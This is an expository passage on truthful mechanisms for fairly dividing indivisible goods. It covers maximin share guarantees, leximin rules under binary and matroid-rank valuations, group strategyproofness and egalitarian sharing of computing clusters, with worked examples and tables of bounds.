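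The same sum appears in a limit on all rules that use only rankings, truthful or not. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis consider agents who all rank many goods in the same order. An agent who gets nothing better than the *i*th good might value each of the *i* − 1 goods above it at 1 and the remaining goods equally, with a total value of 1. Her maximin share is then about 1/(*n* − *i* + 1). A rule that uses only rankings must meet its guarantee for every agent in case she has such values, and adding up what the agents need shows that the guarantee can be at most 1/H*ₙ*.

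Babaioff and colleagues raise the guarantee to order 1/log log *n* by also asking each agent how many of her *n* favourite goods are worth less than a certain fraction of her maximin share, but an agent can then gain a vanishingly small amount by lying.

For two agents, a truthful mechanism guarantees each two thirds of her maximin share. If the agents have different favourites, each gets her own, and the mechanism splits the remaining goods as evenly as possible and tosses a coin to decide who gets which half. If they have the same favourite, it splits all the goods into two bundles, each worth at least two thirds of either agent's maximin share, and again tosses a coin. Babaioff and Frosh (2026), in *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation*, prove that no mechanism that is truthful in expectation can do better. If truthfulness were not required, cut-and-choose would give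 both agents their full shares.

### A sixth of the maximin share, for any number of agents

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues found a mechanism that is truthful in expectation and gives every agent at least a sixth of her maximin share in every draw. Each agent nominates her *n* − 1 favourite goods. Her probability of getting a good starts at 1/*n*, rises by 1/*n* if she nominates it, and falls by 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)) for every other agent who nominates it. Her report affects her own chances only by raising them by 1/*n* for each good she nominates, so she does best by nominating her true favourites.

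Fay, Gus and Hana, who were dividing a desk, a lamp and a chair, each nominate two goods. Fay and Gus nominate the desk and the lamp, and Hana nominates the desk and the chair.

| | Desk | Lamp | Chair | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 40.8 |
| Gus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 42.5 |
| Hana | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 46.7 |

The worst-off agent receives, in expectation, 82 per cent of the fractional optimum, compared with 78 per cent under the probabilistic serial rule, which is not truthful.

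The harder part is finding a lottery with these probabilities in which no agent can end up with very little. Suppose ten agents agree that eight paintings are worth 1 each and that 2,000 beads are worth 2 altogether. Each agent's maximin share is about 1. If each agent draws one good from each group of ten in the ranking, two agents get no painting and only a tenth of the beads each, worth 0.2. A better lottery divides all the beads between these two agents.

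Ma and colleagues generalise this idea. They measure each agent against her truncated proportional share, which is her proportional share after capping the value of every good at the share itself. It is never below her maximin share. They call a good high for an agent if it is worth at least a sixth of this benchmark, so one high good is enough for her. The draw then proceeds in four steps:

1. A random matching gives each agent at most one high good, with the right probabilities. An agent whose chances at her high goods add up to less than 1 sometimes goes without.
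2. An agent who goes without gets a claim to a fraction 1/*k* of each of her other goods, leaving out the most widely nominated goods and those reserved for others in step 1. If *p* is her probability of going without, *k* is the smallest whole number that is at least 2 and at least 2*np*.
3. A second lottery turns the claims into whole goods, which costs her less than the value of one low good.
4. The mechanism hands out the remaining goods so that every agent's overall probabilities match the original ones.

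The choice of *k* ensures that the agents' claims on a good never exceed the whole good. Each agent's expected claim on a good, *p*/*k*, is at most 1/(2*n*), so the expected claims of all *n* agents add up to at most half of the good. The matching also spreads out the agents who go without, so that in any single draw the claims exceed this expectation by at most the largest single claim, which is at most another half. The matching limits how many less popular goods it reserves, because otherwise it could take all the goods meant as compensation. Incentives depend only on the probabilities from the nominations, so the mechanism can use the reported values in these steps without giving anyone a reason to lie.

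This analysis cannot prove a guarantee above one sixth, but the mechanism may do better because the proof leaves out what agents receive in step 4. For up to 31 agents, the guarantee based on rankings, 1/(H*ₙ*₋₁ + 2), is larger than one sixth.

| Truthful mechanisms | Guaranteed fraction of the maximin share | No mechanism of this kind exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, no lottery, all *m* goods handed out | 1/⌊*m*/2⌋ | 1/⌊*m*/2⌋ |
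| Two agents, lottery | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Three agents, lottery | 1/3 | 6/7 |
| *n* agents, lottery using rankings only | 1/(H*ₙ*₋₁ + 2) | 1/H*ₙ* |
| *n* agents, lottery | 1/6 | 9/10 |

The limits of 6/7 and 9/10 come from Babaioff and Frosh. Planners who know the true values can guarantee 11/12 for three agents and a fraction that approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, so requiring truthfulness lowers the best possible guarantee. The instances behind the 9/10 limit have only *n* + 5 goods. With so few goods, some allocation always gives everyone her full maximin share, so the loss in these instances is due to incentives alone.

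### Why the constants do not carry over

An agent who wants fewer than *n* goods has a maximin share of zero, so a guarantee of a sixth of it gives her nothing. In the violin instance, all ten agents rank the violin first. Bu and Tao's lottery, the circle of picking orders and the nomination rule each give agent 1 a one in ten chance of getting it. Otherwise she receives nothing she wants, even though every mechanism meets its guarantee to her.

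In expectation, these mechanisms guarantee no more than the simplest lotteries do. All three give each agent at least 1/*n* of her total expected value, which guarantees 1/*n* of the optimum. Their probabilities depend only on the agents' rankings, so the limit on ordinal rules applies and the worst-case ratio is exactly 1/*n*. Ma and colleagues use numerical values only to decide which goods an agent receives together, which does not affect an additive agent's expected value.

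No mechanism that is truthful in expectation guarantees a positive fraction of OPT in every draw, so a better way of drawing the allocation cannot help in every instance either. The single-minded agent in that proof can get her full maximin share while the allocation reaches only a tiny fraction of OPT.

When the agents' tastes are similar, the constants imply a guarantee relative to OPT. If all the agents have the same valuation, OPT equals the maximin share, and Ma and colleagues' mechanism reaches at least a sixth of it in every draw. If OPT is at most *c* times the smallest maximin share, the mechanism reaches at least 1/(6*c*) of OPT.

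A weaker guarantee holds even when tastes differ, if no good is worth more than 1/*n* of any agent's total. The cap in the truncated proportional share then has no effect, so every agent gets at least 1/(6*n*) of her total value in every draw, and the worst-off agent gets at least that fraction of OPT. Ten heirs dividing hundreds of household items might meet this condition, but a piano worth a fifth of the estate to one of them would violate it.

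## Valuations for which the optimum can be reached truthfully

The proof that deterministic truthful mechanisms cannot guarantee any fraction of OPT relies on one agent who strongly prefers her first choice to her second and another who is almost indifferent between her top two. When agents value all the goods they want equally and the others at zero, they have no strength of preference to exaggerate, and a deterministic truthful mechanism without payments can always reach OPT.

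### Goods that are simply wanted or not wanted

A valuation is binary additive if the agent values each good at 0 or 1 and a bundle at the number of goods in it that she wants. Her report is a list of the goods she wants, and the egalitarian welfare is the smallest number of wanted goods that any agent receives.

The leximin rule, which raises the lowest value as far as possible and then the next lowest, reaches OPT by definition. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (*Fair Division with Binary Valuations*) and Babaioff and colleagues (in work on dichotomous valuations) independently showed that a version of this rule is truthful.

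Suppose that Ivy, Jon and Kim share tickets to seven matches, A to G. Ivy wants A and B, Jon wants A, B and C, and Kim wants C, D, E and F. Nobody wants G. We can start from any division that gives each wanted ticket to somebody who wants it, and improve it by passing tickets along chains of agents:

| | Ivy | Jon | Kim | Tickets each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A, B | C, D, E, F | 0, 2, 4 |
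| Kim passes C to Jon, Jon passes A to Ivy | A | B, C | D, E, F | 1, 2, 3 |
| Jon passes B to Ivy (tie-break) | A, B | C | D, E, F | 2, 1, 3 |

The first chain moves one unit of value from Kim to Ivy and leaves Jon's total unchanged. After that, no chain can raise the lowest value because Ivy and Jon together want only three tickets, so OPT is 1. The last step only determines whether Ivy or Jon gets two tickets.

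The same chains also maximise the product of values. Moving one unit from an agent who has *x* to an agent who has *y* changes the product of their values from *xy* to (*x* − 1)(*y* + 1). The move increases the product, and improves the division by the leximin standard, exactly when *x* is at least *y* + 2. If *x* is *y* + 1, the two agents swap values and neither measure changes.

It is enough to check single chains. Any two divisions that waste no wanted good differ by a set of chains, plus cycles that change nobody's total. Each transfer narrows the gap between the agents at its ends, so if no single chain helps, no combination of them does. Halpern and colleagues draw on several earlier results to show that the two rules always select the same divisions. (If some agent must get nothing, the product rule first maximises the number of agents who get something.)

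With general values, a transfer can lower one agent's value by much less than it raises another's. In the earlier example where the product rule left the worst-off agent with a hundredth of OPT, a swap lowered one agent's value by 297 and raised another's by 39,700. With binary values, every transfer lowers one agent's value by as much as it raises the other's, so the other agent's gain can't compensate for making a poorer agent poorer.

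Babaioff and colleagues prove a stronger property, called Lorenz dominance. For every *k*, the *k* worst-off agents in their division together have at least as much as the *k* worst-off agents in any other division. Taking *k* = 1 shows that the division achieves OPT, and taking *k* = *n* shows that the same division also achieves the highest possible sum.

### Why nobody gains by lying

Jon gets only C, one of the three tickets he wants. If he also claims to want D, the rule can give everybody two tickets, with C and D going to him. Kim loses a ticket and Jon gains one that is worthless to him. If he hides his interest in A, he still gets only C.

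Babaioff and colleagues prove in three steps that no lie works. Suppose a false list brings Jon a certain bundle.

1. If he listed exactly that bundle, he would still get it. A shorter list rules out some divisions, but not the one the rule had already chosen as best.
2. If he then removed the goods he does not really want, he would lose only those goods. Having fewer goods does not weaken his claim to the others.
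3. If he lengthened this list to include everything he truly wants, the number of goods he gets could not fall.

He therefore gets at least as many wanted goods by reporting truthfully as by lying. The proofs of the second and third steps use chains. If either step failed, some chain would improve one of the two divisions, which is impossible because the rule chose that division as best.

The way the rule breaks ties can give an agent a reason to lie. Babaioff and colleagues give an example in which three agents all want the same two goods, and the rule breaks ties in favour of whoever has the shorter list. The third agent, who would otherwise get nothing, can gain a good by claiming to want just one of the goods. They prevent this by fixing a priority order among the agents before anybody reports. Among the leximin divisions, the rule then picks the one that gives the first agent the most,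 then the second, and so on, as it did for Ivy. Halpern and colleagues show how to find this division quickly by starting from any leximin division and searching for at most one chain per agent.

The rule must also throw away goods that nobody wants, such as ticket G. Halpern and colleagues show this with two agents and six goods. Suppose both agents want only *a* and *b*. A rule with any positive guarantee gives each agent one of the two. If it must also hand out the other four goods, one agent, say Ola, gets at least two of those, say *c* and *d*.

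Now suppose Ola really wants *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, while the other agent still wants only *a* and *b*. Ola could get three wanted goods by listing just *a* and *b*, so a truthful rule must give her at least three when she is honest. That leaves the other agent with at most one, although OPT is 2. A deterministic truthful rule that has to hand out everything therefore guarantees at most half of OPT, even with binary valuations. EF1 is easier to achieve under this restriction. By computer search, Halpern and colleagues found a truthful rule for two agents and six goods that hands out everything, wastes no wanted good and is always EF1. They could not determine whether such a rule exists for seven goods.

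### Numbers of goods and shares

These results measure egalitarian welfare by the number of wanted goods each agent gets. If the aim is instead to maximise the smallest fraction that any agent gets of the goods they want, truthfulness and optimality conflict again. Suppose that two agents want *a*, *b* and *c*, and a third wants only *d*. The best possible smallest fraction is 1/3, which requires giving *d* to the third agent and at least one of the other goods to each of the first two. One of those two, say Lea, therefore gets only one good.

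If Lea claims to want *d* as well, one good appears to be only a quarter of her total. The rule must still give *d* to the third agent, who wants nothing else, so the smallest share can return to 1/3 only if Lea gets two of the goods she really wants. Lying would then benefit her, so no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee more than 3/4 of the optimum in shares.

The rule that equalises numbers can do much worse than that. In the earlier example of a collector who wants 99 paintings and 99 people who each want one of them, equalising expected numbers gives everybody 99/100 of a painting. The collector then gets a hundredth of their total, when everybody could have had half of their own total. Counting goods is reasonable if each one meets a similar need, such as a work shift or a meal. It is less convincing if wanting many goods only shows that somebody is easy to please.

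### Goods that can duplicate one another

The rule also works for some valuations that are not additive. Babaioff and colleagues describe art students who want work as museum guides. A student wants as many shifts as possible but may be unable to work two on the same day, in which case a second Monday shift adds nothing. Her value for a bundle is the largest number of its shifts that she can work.

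A valuation is a matroid-rank function if it is submodular and each extra good adds either 0 or 1. If the goods are work shifts, for example, the sets of shifts an agent can work form a matroid, so a smaller workable set can always take on some shift from a larger one and remain workable.

Chains become more complicated because one agent may have to exchange several goods. Suppose Pia can work only shift 1, and Rosa can work shifts 2 and 3. Quin can work shifts 1 and 3, and either 2 or 4 but not both, because they fall on the same day. Sam can work shifts 4, 5 and 6. At first Quin has 1 and 2, Rosa has 3, Sam has 4, 5 and 6, and Pia has nothing. Quin gives shift 1 to Pia and takes 3 from Rosa. Rosa then takes 2 from Quin, which frees Quin to take 4 from Sam. Pia gains a shift, Sam loses one, and Quin and Rosa keep the same number.

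Babaioff and colleagues prove that a Lorenz-dominating division always exists for these valuations and that their mechanism, the leximin rule with a fixed priority order, remains truthful. The mechanism also runs in polynomial time if the valuations have a compact description.

Reaching OPT can now require giving an agent less than her maximin share, which never happens with binary additive valuations. Suppose that agent 2 wants only *a* and *b*, while agent 1 wants both of these and up to two of four other goods. The leximin rule gives *a* and *b* to agent 2 and two other goods to agent 1, so each has 2. But agent 1 could split the six goods into two bundles worth 3 each, so her maximin share is 3. Giving her 3 would leave agent 2 with 1. The leximin rule always gives each agent at least half of her maximin share.

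Barman and Verma (2022) show in *Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations* that no truthful mechanism can always give every agent her full maximin share without wasting value, if renumbering the goods must not change how much the agents' bundles are worth to them.

In a wider class, an agent's value is the highest of several additive valuations, each of which assigns every good a value of 0 or 1. For example, an agent might want either good 1 alone or as many as possible of goods 2, 3 and 4. Babaioff and colleagues prove that for this class no truthful mechanism, even with lotteries, can always maximise the sum of values or always maximise their product. These proofs leave open whether a truthful mechanism could reach OPT.

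### Groups and lotteries

Even when a mechanism is truthful for each agent alone, a group can still gain by coordinating its lies. The weaker form of protection against this rules out lies from which every member of the group gains. The stronger form also rules out lies from which some members gain and none loses.

The leximin rule with fixed priorities has only the weaker protection. Suppose Ann wants *a* and *b*, Ben wants only *a*, Cal wants only *b*, and they have priority in that order. If all three report honestly, Ann gets *b* and Ben gets *a*. If Ann lists only *a*, she gets *a* and Cal gets *b*, so Cal gains at Ben's expense and Ann loses nothing.

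Lotteries can equalise expected values. In *Random Matching under Dichotomous Preferences*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2004) study two groups of people to be matched in pairs, such as workers and firms, where everybody finds each possible partner either acceptable or not. Their lottery makes the chances of getting an acceptable partner as equal as possible, and people on the same side cannot gain by lying together. Their results extend to assigning one good to each agent. In *Multi-unit assignment under dichotomous preferences*, Ortega (2020) obtains a similar result when agents can receive several goods, though he considers only lies that hide wanted goods.

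Halpern and colleagues show that this kind of lottery can reach the optimum both before and after the draw. They first compute the leximin division as if goods could be split, then carry it out with a lottery that gives each agent her expected number of goods, rounded up or down. Every division the lottery can produce is also a leximin division. In the ticket example, Ivy and Jon each expect 1.5 tickets, and a coin toss decides who gets two.

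Running the fixed-priority rule with a random priority order differs slightly from the lottery of Halpern and colleagues. Babaioff and colleagues give an example with eight agents and twelve goods, in which four agents want only the first six goods and the other four want all twelve. The lottery gives every agent 1.5 goods in expectation. Under random priorities, the agents who want only six goods expect about 1.44 each, because at most two of them can have a second good at once, while all four of the others can.

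| Rule | Valuations | Can one agent gain by lying? | Can every member of a group gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin, fixed priorities | Binary additive | No | No (Halpern and colleagues) |
| Leximin, fixed priorities | Matroid-rank | No (Babaioff and colleagues) | No (Barman and Verma) |
| Leximin in expectation | Binary additive | Not in expectation | Not in expectation (Halpern and colleagues) |
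| Leximin, random priorities | Matroid-rank | No, even knowing the draw | Yes, in expectation (Babaioff and colleagues) |

### Wanted goods with slightly different values

Few people value all the goods they want exactly equally. Babaioff and colleagues therefore let each wanted good be worth between 1 and 1 + ε, for some small ε, while unwanted goods are still worth 0.

The leximin rule still does well if it asks agents only for lists. If the agents are honest and the worst-off one gets *k* goods, OPT is at most (1 + ε)*k*, so the rule achieves at least 1/(1 + ε) of OPT. Lying can raise an agent's value by a factor of at most 1 + ε, because it can change which goods she gets but not increase their number.

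A deterministic mechanism that is exactly truthful, however, can no longer guarantee any positive fraction of OPT. Suppose that two agents each value good H at 1 + ε and good L at 1. A mechanism with a positive guarantee must give each of them one good. The agent who gets L can claim that L is worthless to her. OPT for the reported values is still 1, but leaving her with L would give a reported egalitarian welfare of 0, so the mechanism must give her H, which she prefers. However small ε is, the best approximation ratio of a deterministic truthful mechanism therefore falls from 1 to 0. The same argument applies to lotteries that must guarantee a positive fraction of OPT in every draw.

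This is the two-good impossibility again, with the single-minded agent's value for the second good reduced to zero. It requires only that an agent can claim not to want a good that she does want, not that the values of wanted goods differ greatly. A lie by one agent does no harm, since the other agent gets L, which is still worth 1. But if both agents tell the same lie, the rule discards L and one of them gets nothing.

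Babaioff and colleagues prove general efficiency bounds for nearly binary values, but only for the sum of values, not for the value of the worst-off agent. They also show that no truthful-in-expectation mechanism can always hand out every wanted good and choose a leximin division in every draw, even if it ignores the small differences in value.

Their mechanism is truthful in expectation and reaches at least 1/(1 + ε) of the highest sum in every draw. It sets aside one or two goods at random and divides the rest by the leximin rule with random priorities. It then offers the goods set aside to the agents in reverse order of priority, and an agent who takes the first good moves to the back of the line for the second. An agent who hides a good she wants may lose it if the mechanism sets it aside, and one who lists a good she doesn't want may use up her turn. These risks outweigh any gain if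 ε is less than 1/(*nm*³), or less than one in ten million for ten agents and a hundred goods.

In every draw, this mechanism also gives each agent at least 1/(1 + ε) of her maximin share, but it does not guarantee the worst-off agent any positive fraction of OPT. For example, if one agent wants only H and the other wants both H and L, the first agent gets nothing in three draws out of eight, although OPT is at least 1.

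### Pooling resources that the agents already own

A similar rule works when agents contribute the goods themselves. *Egalitarian Resource Sharing Over Multiple Rounds* (Li, Plaxton and Sinha, 2022) studies agents who each own a share of a computing cluster and announce in advance how much they need in each period. Every unit is worth the same to an agent until her need for that period is met, and further units are worth nothing. As with binary goods, agents have no strength of preference to exaggerate. The rule applies leximin to each agent's total use divided by the share she owns.

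Li and colleagues prove that under this rule, no group can lie in a way that helps some members and hurts none. Binary goods divided by lottery are a special case. Knowing the needs in advance can help a great deal. If one of *n* agents needs *n* units in the first period and nothing later, while the others need two units in every period, the rule can give every agent *n* units. Several mechanisms that learn the needs one period at a time give the first agent only one unit.

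Sharing can still make a team worse off. Suppose that ten teams own equal parts of a cluster of ten servers. On Monday every team could use any number of servers, and on Tuesday only the first team has work, enough for one server. Without sharing, the first team would use one server on each day, for a total of two server-days, and each of the others would use one server-day. With sharing, the teams can use eleven server-days in total, and the rule gives each team 1.1. The first team therefore gets only 55 per cent of what it would have had without sharing, and this figure approaches one half as the number of teams grows.

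Under the rule, a team's total use is always at least half of what it would be without sharing. For any team, we can divide the periods into two kinds. In the first kind, this team and others doing no better than it, relative to their contributions, use up the whole supply, so its total use in those periods is at least its proportional share. In the second kind, the team gets everything it asks for. Without sharing, it could use at most its proportional share in the first kind of period and its full need in the second. Its total under the rule is at least as large as each of these two amounts, so it is at least half of their sum.

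The Monday and Tuesday example shows that no rule that maximises the smallest value can guarantee more than half. Li and colleagues prove that no such rule is truthful if it considers only divisions that leave nobody worse off than not sharing.
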